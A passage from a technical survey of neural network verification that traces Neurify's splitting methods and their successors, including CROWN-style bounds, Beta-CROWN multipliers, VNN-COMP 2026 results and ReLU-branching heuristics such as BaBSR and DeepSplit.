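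The bug casts some doubt on the results that Wang and colleagues published in 2018 for the convolutional MNIST network and the self-driving network DAVE. It probably didn't change the overall pattern on MNIST, because Henriksen found similar results after the fix, with nearly every image proved at ε = 1 and 2 and almost none at ε = 10. The DAVE results had no similar check.

Henriksen also found that Neurify began splitting at the fully connected layers of the convolutional network and skipped the convolutional ones. It could then run out of ReLUs to split while the bounds were still too loose, in which case it reported an "underflow". This happened for every image it left undecided at ε = 5, 10 and 15, so more time would not have helped. Neurify's completeness depends on splitting every overestimated ReLU, so the program was not complete on this network.

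Neurify's memory use is harder to assess. Botoeva and colleagues ran it on a computer with 16 GB of memory, while Henriksen used 128 GB and reports no memory failures on fully connected networks of up to the same size. The two tests also used different network weights and different limits on how much each pixel could change, so the extra memory may not be the only reason for the different results.

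None of the groups reports a wrong answer from Neurify on ACAS Xu. Bak and colleagues say that all the tools they ran there gave consistent results. Henriksen warns, however, that floating-point errors could in principle make Neurify, Marabou and VeriNet unsound. In Neurify, the risk comes from the linear solver.

### Solvers, threads and versions

These tests compare whole programs, so a difference in running time can have many causes. VeriNet and Venus use the commercial solver Gurobi, while Neurify uses lp_solve and nnenum uses GLPK, both of which are free. Bak and colleagues note that Gurobi is probably faster than GLPK. On MNIST, Botoeva and colleagues gave Neurify one thread and Venus four processes. They also tuned Venus's settings for each type of network. Yin and colleagues ran Neurify with 128 threads on eight cores, which may have slowed it down.

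The way a test counts undecided cases can matter even more. Yin and colleagues report that LayerSAR was 114 times faster than Neurify on ACAS Xu. Five cases that Neurify left undecided, counted as an hour each, make up 84% of its total time. Without them, LayerSAR is about 18 times faster. A longer time limit would have increased the reported speedup if Neurify still failed on the same cases.

The program had also changed since 2018. According to Henriksen, the version available in 2020 kept one linear formula per neuron and a table of possible errors, instead of separate lower and upper formulas. It also split ReLUs one layer at a time, whereas in the paper it chooses them by gradient. Both accounts could be true if the program orders the ReLUs by gradient within each layer.

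Yin and colleagues tested parts of Neurify's design separately by putting several splitting rules into LayerSAR and running each on ACAS Xu. On properties 1, 3 and 4, which every rule settled completely, choosing ReLUs by gradient was 6 to 16 times faster than choosing them at random, a comparison missing from the Neurify paper. LayerSAR's usual rule of splitting in layer order was 6 to 15 times faster than the gradient rule. Replacing LayerSAR's relaxation with Neurify's raised the total time for all four properties from 188 to 260 seconds, so the relaxation mattered much less than the order of the splits.

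### Did Neurify split inputs or ReLUs on ACAS Xu?

The Neurify paper presents ReLU splitting as its general method, but attributes the speedup on ACAS Xu to the relaxation. Its appendix plots running time against search depth for ACAS Xu, but this doesn't show whether Neurify split ReLUs or inputs there, because halving inputs also produces a search tree.

Later papers mostly describe Neurify as splitting the input. Wu and colleagues are the most explicit, writing that Neurify splits the input region on ACAS Xu and uses solvers to handle the ReLUs on other networks. Bak and colleagues describe it as a faster version of ReluVal that splits intervals according to gradients. Yin and colleagues, who worked with the code, call its method "gradient guided input splitting" in their account of the experiments, but write elsewhere in the paper that it splits neurons. The two statements are compatible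 if Neurify treats ACAS Xu differently from image networks.

Botoeva and colleagues cite Neurify's weak results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as evidence that input splitting fails when there are many inputs. They assume Neurify split inputs on those datasets, but both its paper and Henriksen's observations contradict this.

An experiment on LayerSAR indirectly supports input splitting. After each ReLU split, LayerSAR solves linear programs to find how far the new sign constraint narrows the range of each input, then recomputes its bounds over the smaller box. When Yin and colleagues narrowed only one of the five inputs, the total time on the 180 cases rose from about three minutes to five days. When they narrowed none, LayerSAR failed to verify most of the properties.

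The loop in the Neurify paper gives the sign constraints to the solver but doesn't use them to narrow the inputs, so it resembles the version of LayerSAR that failed. If Neurify had worked this way on ACAS Xu, it would probably have settled fewer than the 175 of 180 cases it did. The comparison is imperfect because LayerSAR uses a different relaxation and splits ReLUs in a different order.

Neurify therefore probably split inputs on ACAS Xu, though the evidence is second-hand and only the released source code could confirm it. If Neurify did split inputs, its speedup over ReluVal on those networks comes from the tighter relaxation and better engineering, and the only evidence for replacing input bisection with ReLU splitting comes from networks with many inputs.

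## How later verifiers compute and tighten bounds

On the ACAS Xu problems, Neurify bounded each case with linear formulas in the inputs, regardless of how it split the problem, and gave the lower bound of every overestimated ReLU a fixed slope. On image networks, it also solved a linear program for each case. Later verifiers kept the linear formulas, made the slope adjustable and largely dropped the linear programs.

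### Linear bounds, substituted backward

The linear bounds in current tools come mainly from Fast-Lin. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) generalised Fast-Lin into a method called CROWN. The Neurify paper mentions CROWN as Fast-Lin's follow-up. CROWN accepts any two lines that enclose a neuron's activation function, so the lines need not be parallel and the function need not be a ReLU. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presented a similar method, DeepPoly.

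Neurify carries its formulas forward from the inputs, while CROWN and DeepPoly work backward, as Fast-Lin does. They store each neuron's bounds as formulas in terms of the neurons in the previous layer, then substitute these formulas one layer at a time until only the inputs remain.

Singh and colleagues illustrate DeepPoly on a network whose first layer is the small network from earlier sections, with x and y in [−1, 1], a = ReLU(x + y) and b = ReLU(x − y). One of its outputs is g = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b) + 1. Since a and b are never negative, ReLU(a + b) = a + b. The difference a − b lies in [−2, 2], so the upper line for ReLU(a − b) is 0.5(a − b) + 1.

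- **Backward:** g is at most (a + b) + 0.5(a − b) + 2, which simplifies to 1.5a + 0.5b + 2. Replacing a and b with their upper lines gives x + 0.5y + 4, so g is at most 5.5.
- **Forward:** Neurify's upper formulas for a + b and a − b are x + 2 and y + 1. Neither is ever negative, so both pass through their ReLUs and g is at most x + y + 4, or 6.

The true maximum is 5. The forward pass loses accuracy because it replaces b with its upper line to bound a + b and with its lower line to bound a − b, although b has only one value at a time. This is the dependency problem again, now between neurons that share an earlier ReLU. The backward pass instead adds up b's weights, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, before it chooses a line.

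Backward substitution isn't always tighter than Neurify's forward rules, because it uses one input range per ReLU, while Neurify keeps separate ranges for the lower and upper formulas. For example, let c = ReLU(a + b − 1.5), the third ReLU from earlier sections. With Neurify's lines at a and b, the forward rules give an upper bound of 1 on c − x/2, while backward substitution gives 1.25.

The backward pass also takes more computation, because it needs the input range of every earlier ReLU and must run again for each neuron to find those ranges. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this takes on the order of m²n³ operations in total for m layers of n neurons. They bounded networks with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

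### From a fixed lower slope to an optimized one

Neurify and Fast-Lin give the lower line a slope of u/(u − l). CROWN and DeepPoly give it a slope of 1 when u > −l and 0 when u < −l, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. When u = −l, CROWN uses 1 and DeepPoly uses 0.

The next step came in *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which treats each lower slope as a variable between 0 and 1 instead of fixing it in advance, and adjusts it to tighten the bound being computed. Later papers call this method α-CROWN, after the symbol for the slope.

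The table compares the three approaches on one ReLU with input z in [−1, 3] and output h. All use the same upper line, 0.75(z + 1). The last three columns give upper bounds on three outputs, each of which has a true maximum of 0. (A network can produce the z terms, up to a constant, with a ReLU that is always on.)

| Method | Lower slope | Area between the lines | Bound on −h | Bound on z/2 − h | Bound on z − h |
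|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurify, Fast-Lin | 0.75 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| α-CROWN | 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the output | 6, 4 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest area doesn't guarantee the best bound. Here Neurify's slope gives tighter bounds than CROWN's on two of the three outputs, but on trained networks CROWN's rule did better on average. Zhang and colleagues proved robustness for an ε 21% larger than Fast-Lin's on a four-layer MNIST network and 26% larger on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, in about twice the time. Fast-Lin also substitutes backward, so this gain comes from the slopes.

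α-CROWN finds its slopes by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. For z/2 − h, a slope s above 0.5 gives the bound s − 0.5. The bound falls as s falls, so two steps of 0.25 from CROWN's slope of 1 reach the best value. Since all these slopes are valid, the verifier can stop at any point without risking a false proof.

Optimizing the slopes also recovers the precision Neurify lost when it replaced the triangle's two lower edges with one line. A line with slope s is a weighted average of those edges, 0 and z, and gradient descent sets the weights. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program with Ehlers's triangles if both use the same input ranges for the ReLUs.

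α-CROWN can even beat that linear program, because it can tighten the ranges too. In DeepPoly's example, lower slopes of 0 at a and b show that a + b lies in [0, 3], so the next ReLU needs no relaxation. Slopes of 1 give only [−2, 3]. A linear program usually takes its ranges from a cheaper method and can't improve them while it runs.

Xu and colleagues reported a speedup of about 30 times over a basic search that solves a linear program for each case. They still needed a linear solver because α-CROWN cannot use the sign constraints that come from splitting ReLUs. Without those constraints, the verifier may not detect that a case contains no inputs, so it can keep failing to prove the property for that case.

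### Turning a sign constraint into a multiplier

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removed this last need for a solver. Shiqi Wang was also first author on the ReluVal and Neurify papers.

The earlier example x + 1 − ReLU(x), for x in [−1, 1], shows how their method works. When the ReLU is off, the output is x + 1. Neurify needs its linear solver to apply the constraint x ≤ 0, which lowers the upper bound from 2 to 1.

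Beta-CROWN adds a term to the formula instead. For any number β ≥ 0, the term −βx is never negative in this case, because x is never positive. So

x + 1 ≤ x + 1 − βx = (1 − β)x + 1

holds at every input that belongs to the case. The verifier can now forget the constraint and maximise the right-hand side over the whole box, which gives 1 + |1 − β|.

| β | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
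| 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 |

Gradient descent moves β from 0 towards 1, where the bound is exact. As with the slopes, any permitted β gives a valid bound, and a poor choice only makes it looser. In optimization theory, β is a Lagrange multiplier, which penalizes breaking a constraint instead of forbidding it.

In a deep network, the multiplier enters during backward substitution. Suppose the pass reaches a ReLU with input z and output h, and the total weight on h is w. For an upper bound, there are three possibilities:

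- If the verifier hasn't split the ReLU, it replaces h with a line in z, as before.
- If the case has the ReLU on, it replaces w·h with (w + β)z.
- If the case has the ReLU off, it replaces w·h with −βz.

The pass then continues to the previous layer. Lower bounds use the opposite signs for β.

Beta-CROWN also avoids Neurify's difficulty with sign constraints in deeper layers, because it applies the constraint to z itself. Later substitutions then replace z with valid bounds, whatever the sign of its weight.

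Multipliers can also reveal that a case is empty. If one split requires x ≥ 0.5 and another requires x ≤ −0.5, the verifier can add β(x − 0.5) − β(x + 0.5), which equals −β. Raising β then lowers the upper bound without limit, which is correct because no input satisfies both constraints. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that ReLU splitting with these bounds is complete. They also prove that, for fixed input ranges, the bound from the best slopes and multipliers equals the optimum of a linear program with Ehlers's triangles and all the sign constraints. That program has variables for every neuron, so it is larger and tighter than Neurify's.

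The practical gain comes from processing large batches of cases together on a GPU. This is possible because every case needs the same matrix multiplications, with different ranges, slopes and multipliers. Linear solvers are hard to run this way.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a one-hour limit. The table gives the average time and the share of timeouts for three verifiers. All three choose which ReLUs to split using versions of the same scoring rule, so they differ mainly in their bounds and hardware.

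| Method for bounding each case | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 2,368 s, 36% | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,751 s, 39% |
| α-CROWN without sign constraints | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% |
| Beta-CROWN | 226 s, 6% | 118 s, 3% | 6 s, 0% |

By these averages, Beta-CROWN is 10, 24 and 449 times faster than linear programs, and 3, 4 and 17 times faster than α-CROWN alone. The paper's headline claim of "up to three orders of magnitude" is a best case. Timeouts count as one hour, which understates the gains. However, the figures for the other two methods are those their authors reported, so the computers may differ. Neurify wasn't in the comparison.

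Most of Beta-CROWN's advantage over linear programs came from checking more cases per second. On the Base network, it checked around 2,250 cases per second, while the linear-program verifier checked about one every 2.3 seconds. In total, Beta-CROWN checked 500 times as many cases in a tenth of the time.

### What the leading tools computed in 2025 and 2026

Beta-CROWN became part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2021 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. The 2025 edition had eight teams (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition had thirteen tools and 3,618 problems, and α,β-CROWN came first again (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table lists the top four, with details from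 the teams' own descriptions.

| Place in 2026 | Tool | How it computes bounds | Linear or mixed-integer solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Backward linear bounds with optimized slopes and multipliers, plus cutting planes | Mixed-integer programs for smaller networks |
| 2 | vibecheck | Several methods, including zonotopes and α-CROWN-style slopes | Mixed-integer programs |
| 3 | PyRAT | Zonotopes | None named |
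| 4 | NeuralSAT | Approximate bounds inside a logical search | Linear programs |

The ranking depends more on how many benchmarks a tool can handle than on its speed. A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer within the time limit, with no bonus for being faster, and every benchmark counts equally. A tool that skips a benchmark therefore gets the same score on it as one that fails it.

The α,β-CROWN team traces the verifier's bounds to CROWN, α-CROWN and Beta-CROWN. Its cutting planes are newer. A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that the real network always satisfies but its relaxation can violate. In the small network, the separate upper lines for a and b show only that a + b ≤ x + 2, so the output f = a + b could reach 3. The stronger constraint a + b ≤ x + 1 holds at the four corners of the box. It also holds everywhere inside the box, because a + b is convex and a convex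 function that is on or below a plane at the corners stays on or below it in between. This constraint proves that f is at most 2 without splits, while Neurify needs three cases.

A cutting plane can enter the backward pass through a multiplier, just as a sign constraint does. Adding x + 1 − a − b, which is never negative, to f gives the upper bound x + 1. Finding useful constraints among the huge number of valid ones is difficult. α,β-CROWN uses two methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. BICCOS infers constraints from cases that the search has already settled. For example, suppose the verifier has proved the property wherever ReLU p is on and ReLU q is off. If s is 1 for a ReLU that is on and 0 for one that is off, the constraint s_p ≤ s_q excludes that combination from the rest of the search.

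NeuralSAT records such facts as logical clauses, using conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from Boolean satisfiability solvers. It would store the same fact as "p is off or q is on". This makes it closer in structure to Planet than to Neurify, although it gets its bounds from an approximation of the network. Its team says it needs no tuning for individual benchmarks.

PyRAT, vibecheck and several lower-placed tools use zonotopes, another way to avoid the forward pass's loss of precision. A zonotope gives each overestimated ReLU its own error variable and keeps it in every later formula, so errors from the same ReLU can cancel. On DeepPoly's example, a forward zonotope pass also bounds g by 5.5. Zonotopes need two parallel lines around each ReLU, and Neurify and Fast-Lin used the closest valid pair, so their fixed slope remains a natural choice for zonotopes.

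Two developers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. Its second place suggests that the main bounding techniques are now documented well enough to reimplement quickly, though the developers had experience, since their group also makes nnenum.

SuperSimple, a minimal baseline, helps show how much the bounds achieve without splitting. It looks for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN. It came ninth, ahead of four other tools, although three of those skipped many benchmarks and the fourth, Agate, had a bug that invalidated its counterexamples. The benchmark designers also treated CROWN as a minimum standard, removing the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet images that plain CROWN could verify.

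Six of the thirteen descriptions still name linear or mixed-integer programming, including that of nnenum, which uses GLPK. α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming for small networks, where an exact solver can finish and its tighter answers justify the time. In 2021, Wang, Zhang and colleagues had already found this useful on four small fully connected MNIST networks, where they spent up to 80% of the time budget on mixed-integer programs that tightened some of the ReLUs' input ranges before any splitting began.

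Faster bounds are useful only if they are correct. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. One benchmark encodes logic puzzles with known solutions, and another contains hidden counterexamples that gradient searches tend to miss. Both can reveal false proofs. Floating-point rounding can still make bounds incorrect. ReluVal and Neurify rounded their bounds outward on CPUs to prevent this, and the PyRAT team claims floating-point soundness only for its CPU version.

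## How later verifiers choose what to split

Even with the best bounds, a verifier has to split some problems, and a poor choice near the top of the search can double all the work below it. Neurify split the ReLU with the largest output gradient. Later verifiers score each ReLU by both its influence on the output and the error that splitting it would remove.

### The size of the error

Two ReLUs with the same gradient show why the error matters. Let P = ReLU(x₁ + y₁), with x₁ in [−1, 0] and y₁ in [0, 1], so its input ranges over [−1, 1]. Let Q = ReLU(x₂ + y₂), with x₂ in [−0.1, 0] and y₂ in [0, 1], so its input ranges over [−0.1, 1]. The output is f = P + Q + x₁ − y₁ + x₂ − y₂, and the property is that f is at most 0.2. The true maximum is 0, so the property holds, but the upper lines for P and Q only prove that f is at most 0.591.

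| ReLU to split | Input range | Output gradient | Largest relaxation error | f at most after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | [−1, 1] | 1 | 0.5 | 0.091 |
| Q | [−0.1, 1] | 1 | 0.091 | 0.5 |

Neurify's score is 1 for both ReLUs, so it could start with either. Starting with P proves the property in two cases, while starting with Q takes four because P must still be split in both of Q's cases. If Q had a slightly larger weight than P, Neurify would always start with Q.

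BaBSR, which Bunel, Lu and colleagues proposed in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, avoids this mistake by estimating how much a split would tighten the output bound. Suppose the verifier wants an upper bound and its backward pass puts a total weight w on the output of a ReLU with input range [l, u]. Let s = u/(u − l) be the slope of the relaxed lines and b the constant in the ReLU's input formula. The estimated improvement is

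max(w·s·b, w·s·b − w·b) + max(w, 0) · (−ul/(u − l))

The first term covers the constant b, which adds w·s·b to the bound before the split. After the split, it adds nothing if the ReLU is off and w·b if it is on, and BaBSR takes the larger of the two reductions. The second term is the height of the upper line at zero, which disappears in both cases. P and Q have no constant and a weight of 1, so BaBSR scores P at 0.5 and Q at 0.091, and splits P. It scores every ReLU in the network in one backward pass.

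*Learning to Split* prints this score without the l in the numerator of the last term. That version would give the ranges [−1, 1] and [−10, 10] the same score, although the second causes ten times the error. Bunel and colleagues derive the score from a bound formula that does include l.

BaBSR's score uses only the constants in the bound, so it can overestimate or underestimate how much a split will help. For x in [−1, 1], the relaxation gives an upper bound of 1 on the output ReLU(x), which is already exact, yet BaBSR predicts an improvement of 0.5. For the output −ReLU(x), the upper bound is 0.5 too high and a split would make it exact, but BaBSR's score is 0 because the relaxation's lower line has no constant. Bunel and colleagues nevertheless report that BaBSR chooses ReLUs much more successfully than Neurify's gradient score, and several later verifiers adopted BaBSR as their default.

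Neurify finishes one branch before starting another, while BaBSR always continues with the case whose bound is furthest from a proof, according to *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021). This can lead to a counterexample sooner, but it doesn't reduce the work when the property holds, since the verifier then has to settle every case.

### VeriNet's error table

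VeriNet measures the same kind of error using one linear formula per neuron and a table of corrections. It calculates each formula as if every earlier overestimated ReLU followed its lower line. The entry E(k, h) is the most that output k could change if ReLU h followed its upper line instead. Positive entries raise the upper bound on k, and negative ones reduce the lower bound.

For an image of the digit c, let T be the set of digits that the bounds have not yet ruled out. Henriksen gives ReLU h the score

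s(h) = |T| · |min(E(c, h), 0)| + the sum over t in T of max(E(t, h), 0)

The first term is the amount by which h lowers the correct digit's score. It counts once for each remaining rival, because raising the correct digit's score helps against all of them. Suppose the image shows a 7, and the remaining rivals are 1 and 9. A ReLU with entries of −0.2 for 7, 0.3 for 1 and 0 for 9 gets 2 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7, so it ranks ahead of a ReLU whose only nonzero entry is 0.6 for 1.

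The score treats the outputs separately, although VeriNet's proof depends on the difference between two of them. If h has an entry of 0.5 for both output 7 and output 1, the errors cancel in the difference, but h still scores 0.5.

VeriNet splits the ReLU with the highest score across all layers, including the convolutional layers that Neurify skipped. On a CIFAR-10 network with 56,384 ReLUs, it settled 48 of 50 images at ε = 0.1 but proved none robust at ε = 0.5. Henriksen did not test the score separately from VeriNet's other changes, so these results don't show how much the score contributed.

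### DeepSplit and the effect on later ReLUs

Splitting an early ReLU also narrows the input ranges of later ReLUs, which tightens their relaxations. Henriksen and Lomuscio call this the indirect effect, and the removal of the ReLU's own error from the output bound the direct effect. DeepSplit, their successor to VeriNet, adds the two:

s(h) = direct(h) + the sum over later ReLUs k of α(h, k) · s(k)

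DeepSplit's direct score generalises VeriNet's to other properties, such as those of ACAS Xu. α(h, k) estimates the share of k's error that splitting h would remove. If h contributes a positive error to k's input, α is that error divided by k's upper bound. If the error is negative, the divisor is k's lower bound. DeepSplit uses these ratios because k needs no relaxation once either bound reaches 0. It starts with the last hidden layer, where there is no indirect effect, and works backward.

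For example, suppose k's input ranges over [−1, 2] and k's score is 0.667. If h contributes an error of 0.6 to k's input, α is 0.6/2 = 0.3 and h gains 0.2 from the indirect effect. With an error of −0.6, α is 0.6 and h gains 0.4. These estimates are rough, but they rank the two changes correctly. Reducing the upper bound from 2 to 1.4 actually cuts k's relaxation error by 12.5%, and raising the lower bound from −1 to −0.4 cuts it by 50%.

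DeepSplit ignores a third effect, which is that after a split the formula uses the exact ReLU instead of its lower linear bound. Henriksen and Lomuscio found that this effect mattered little in practice. But it is the whole benefit of splitting when the output is −ReLU(x), so DeepSplit misses that benefit, as BaBSR does.

On three fully connected MNIST networks, DeepSplit was 90 times faster than VeriNet and 157 times faster than nnenum. On four convolutional networks, it was 12.3 times faster than VeriNet and 7.4 times faster than nnenum. The paper describes these speedups as one to two orders of magnitude. Each speedup compares the cases that each tool settled fastest, so the two tools may have been timed on different cases.

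The better score explains only part of the gain. Henriksen and Lomuscio removed one component at a time on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs:

| Version of DeepSplit | Cases settled | Time (s) | Average branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 75 | 31.6 | 8,643 |
| Without the indirect score | 75 | 429.9 | 174,040 |
| Without backward bounds | 72 | 5,568.3 | 1,470,569 |
| With a looser encoding of the sign constraints | 75 | 184.7 | 82,966 |

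The indirect score made DeepSplit 13.6 times faster by changing the order of splits. Adding backward bounds to the forward ones made it 176 times faster. Both results come from a single small network.

### Trying a split before choosing it

A verifier can also test a split by calculating the bounds in both cases. This measures the actual improvement, so it would correct both of BaBSR's errors on ReLU(x) and −ReLU(x). But testing every ReLU this way takes too much computation. With 1,024 overestimated ReLUs, each decision would need 2,048 bound calculations.

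Filtered smart branching, introduced in the 2021 paper on Lagrangian decomposition, makes this practical. It ranks the ReLUs by BaBSR score, calculates tighter bounds for both cases of each of the top few, and splits the one that gives the best bounds. A shortlist of ten needs only 20 of these calculations. However, a ReLU that BaBSR wrongly scores near 0 may never reach the shortlist.

α,β-CROWN currently uses filtered smart branching, according to Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*. They extend it by looking two splits ahead. For each candidate, their method calculates the bounds in both cases, picks a further ReLU in each case and splits that too. This takes six bound calculations per candidate, or 60 for a shortlist of ten, so they use it only near the top of the search, where a good choice saves the most work.

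The scores favour splits that help in both cases, because the verifier has to settle both. In Marabou, if a split fixes the state of m other ReLUs in one case and n in the other, its score is mn/(m + n + 1). A split that fixes nine ReLUs in one case and one in the other scores 0.8, while a split that fixes five in each scores 2.3. α,β-CROWN applies the same formula to improvements in the bounds.

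Looking ahead can also yield facts that hold without any split. If one ReLU's input is at least 0.1 when a second ReLU is on and at least 0.2 when the second is off, the first ReLU's input is always positive, and the verifier never needs to split that ReLU. Davis and colleagues use such facts only in Marabou. In α,β-CROWN, narrowing a ReLU's range can switch the slope of its lower line and loosen later bounds.

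Davis and colleagues report consistent speedups in both tools and up to 57% more problems solved. The formula they print for Marabou's shortlist seems to be wrong. It is meant to favour ReLUs whose state is most undecided, but it ranks a ReLU with input range [−0.1, 1] above one with [−1, 1].

### Why input splitting survived

Bisecting inputs still makes sense when there are few of them, because it narrows the ranges of ReLUs in every layer. It also never creates a case that contains no inputs, as contradictory ReLU splits can. ReLU splitting makes more sense with 784 inputs, so *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) considers only that method.

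PyRAT, one of the leading tools, still offers input splitting for networks with few inputs. DeepSplit can mix input and ReLU splits. It scores each input by how much halving its range would narrow the ranges of the ReLUs, and splits whichever input or ReLU has the highest score. It considers inputs only down to a set depth in the search, because its guarantee of finishing depends on eventually splitting every ReLU.

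Later work has also changed the rule ReluVal used for choosing which input to halve. Bunel and colleagues compute a fast bound for both halves of every input, then split the input whose worse half has the best bound. This takes ten bound calculations per split for ACAS Xu but 1,568 for MNIST.

Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, criticise ReluVal's rule of multiplying the gradient by the width of the range. The largest possible gradient may be a loose estimate, or may occur only in a tiny part of the box. They choose the input that most reduces the relaxation at the ReLUs instead. In optimization, a shadow price is the rate at which the best value changes when a constraint moves slightly, and linear solvers return these rates with their answers. Rubies-Royo and colleagues use them to predict each ReLU's range [l′, u′] after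 an input is halved, and choose the input that minimises

L = the sum over all ReLUs of max(0, u′) · (−min(0, l′))

Each term is twice the area of Ehlers's triangle, and L is 0 when no ReLU needs a relaxation.

L doesn't measure how much each ReLU affects the output. In the small network from earlier sections, halving either input reduces L from 8 to 4, although halving x tightens the output bound more. The gradient rule correctly chooses x here.

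Rubies-Royo and colleagues tested both rules on ten ACAS Xu properties with the same linear-program bounds, so the differences come from which input each rule splits. The shadow-price rule needed fewer boxes on eight properties. On property 3, the number fell from 464 to 164 and the time by 64%. On six others, the time fell by 8% to 23%. On property 8, however, the shadow-price rule needed 245 boxes instead of 95. Both rules could probably be improved, since neither combines the error at a ReLU with its influence on the output.

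### Cutting the input space along a ReLU's boundary

Halving an input's range narrows the ranges of many ReLUs but may not determine whether any of them is active or inactive. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, show this with a network that computes the larger of two inputs x and y in [0, 1] as ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x). The output never exceeds 1, but Neurify's relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. However often a verifier halves the ranges of x and y, the second ReLU remains undecided in the box containing x = y = 1, so the bound there stays above 1.

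Their tool, DCut, cuts the square along the line y = x instead. The output is y on one side, where the second ReLU is on, and x on the other, where it is off. Both are at most 1, so this one cut proves the property.

Standard bound calculations need a box, and each side of this cut is a triangle. For the side where y ≥ x, DCut proceeds as follows:

1. It changes to new coordinates, here proportional to y − x and x + y, so that the cut becomes a face of a box.
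2. It solves small linear programs to find the range of each new coordinate. In this case y − x lies in [0, 1] and x + y in [0, 2].
3. It calculates bounds over this new box. The output bound is still 1.5, because the box includes points outside the original square, but the second ReLU is now known to be on.
4. It returns to the original coordinates and recalculates the bounds with this ReLU fixed, which gives an output of y and a bound of 1.

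DCut splits the input space and a ReLU at once. Dividing the input space, as ReluVal does, lets the verifier recalculate every layer's bounds over a smaller region. The cut also fixes the state of a chosen ReLU, as Neurify's sign constraints do. In deeper layers, DCut makes up to three cases, as Liu and colleagues' version of Neurify does. One of them leaves the ReLU undecided, and Hjort and Rezine do not guarantee that the search will end.

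On ACAS Xu, DCut analysed fewer subproblems than ReluVal on 93.53% of the network-property pairs. For one network on property 1, DCut needed 17,532 subproblems and ReluVal needed 621,592, about 35 times as many. For one network on property 3, DCut needed 64 and ReluVal needed 33,000, about 500 times as many. But DCut was faster on only 11.58% of the pairs, because it solves linear programs for every cut.

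The comparison with ReluVal probably overstates the benefit of the cuts. Hjort and Rezine built DCut from ReluVal's code, but they also added Neurify's relaxation and reused bounds from earlier subproblems, neither of which ReluVal did. The tighter relaxation alone can greatly reduce the number of boxes. Testing a version of DCut that halved inputs but kept the other two changes would show how much the cuts contribute.

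### Learning from the solver and from earlier searches

A spurious counterexample can also help choose which ReLU to split. Neurify uses its solver's point only to check for a real violation, but Marabou can choose a split by measuring how badly the relaxed solution violates each ReLU. If the solution assigns a ReLU the input z and output h, the violation is the smaller of h − z and h, which is 0 when the ReLU behaves correctly. For the output ReLU(x), the relaxed maximum is at x = 1, where the violation is 0, which correctly indicates that a split would be useless. For P and Q, the violations at the relaxed maximum are 0.5 and 0.091.

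Marabou has two rules besides BaBSR. Polarity splits first on ReLUs whose range is most evenly balanced around zero, regardless of their influence on the output. Pseudo-impact keeps a running average of how much earlier splits on each ReLU reduced the total violation.

In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz used reinforcement learning, which trains a program through rewards, to choose which ReLU to split. The program's inputs are each ReLU's input range, current state, and violation, polarity and BaBSR scores, along with the search depth, the number of splits so far and the number of undecided ReLUs. The penalty for a split is the number of splits needed below it, divided by the number in a full search tree. With ten undecided ReLUs, a full tree has 1,023 splits, so a choice that leads to 50 splits has a penalty of 0.049.

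The program first learned from the decisions of existing rules and then from its own, over 45,000 splits in total. Training took about two hours and used about 5% of the queries. The table shows results on the remaining queries, with a one-hour limit per query. The average times count each timeout as an hour.

| Rule | ACAS Xu safety queries settled (of 170) | Average time (s) | Robustness queries settled (of 2,970) | Average time (s) |
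|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 147 | 693 | 2,848 | 328 |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 | 2,826 | 349 |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 | 2,794 | 377 |
| Pseudo-impact | 107 | 1,347 | 2,407 | 750 |

The learned rule beat every hand-written one, but its advantage over the best of them was small. It settled two more safety queries than BaBSR, and its average time on robustness queries was 5.9% below polarity's. Compared with polarity, it saved about 3.7 hours on the safety queries and 17 hours on the robustness queries, which is more than the two hours of training. All the robustness queries concern one network, so the results don't show whether the rule transfers to other networks. Every version used pseudo-impact for the first three levels of splits, where choices matter most.

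nnenum had already solved all 180 of the original safety queries on a laptop in 2020. Swisa and Katz ran Marabou on one processor with 2 GB of memory, which accounts for some of the difference. Even so, choosing better ReLUs to split did not make up for weaknesses in the rest of Marabou.

### What became of Neurify's splitting ideas

| Idea in Neurify | Outcome | Tool or method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
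| Split ReLUs into on and off cases | Kept | α,β-CROWN, Marabou | Davis and colleagues |
| Score ReLUs with a backward pass | Kept | BaBSR | *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* |
| Rank ReLUs by gradient alone | Altered: the score includes the relaxation error | BaBSR, VeriNet | Bunel and colleagues; Henriksen |
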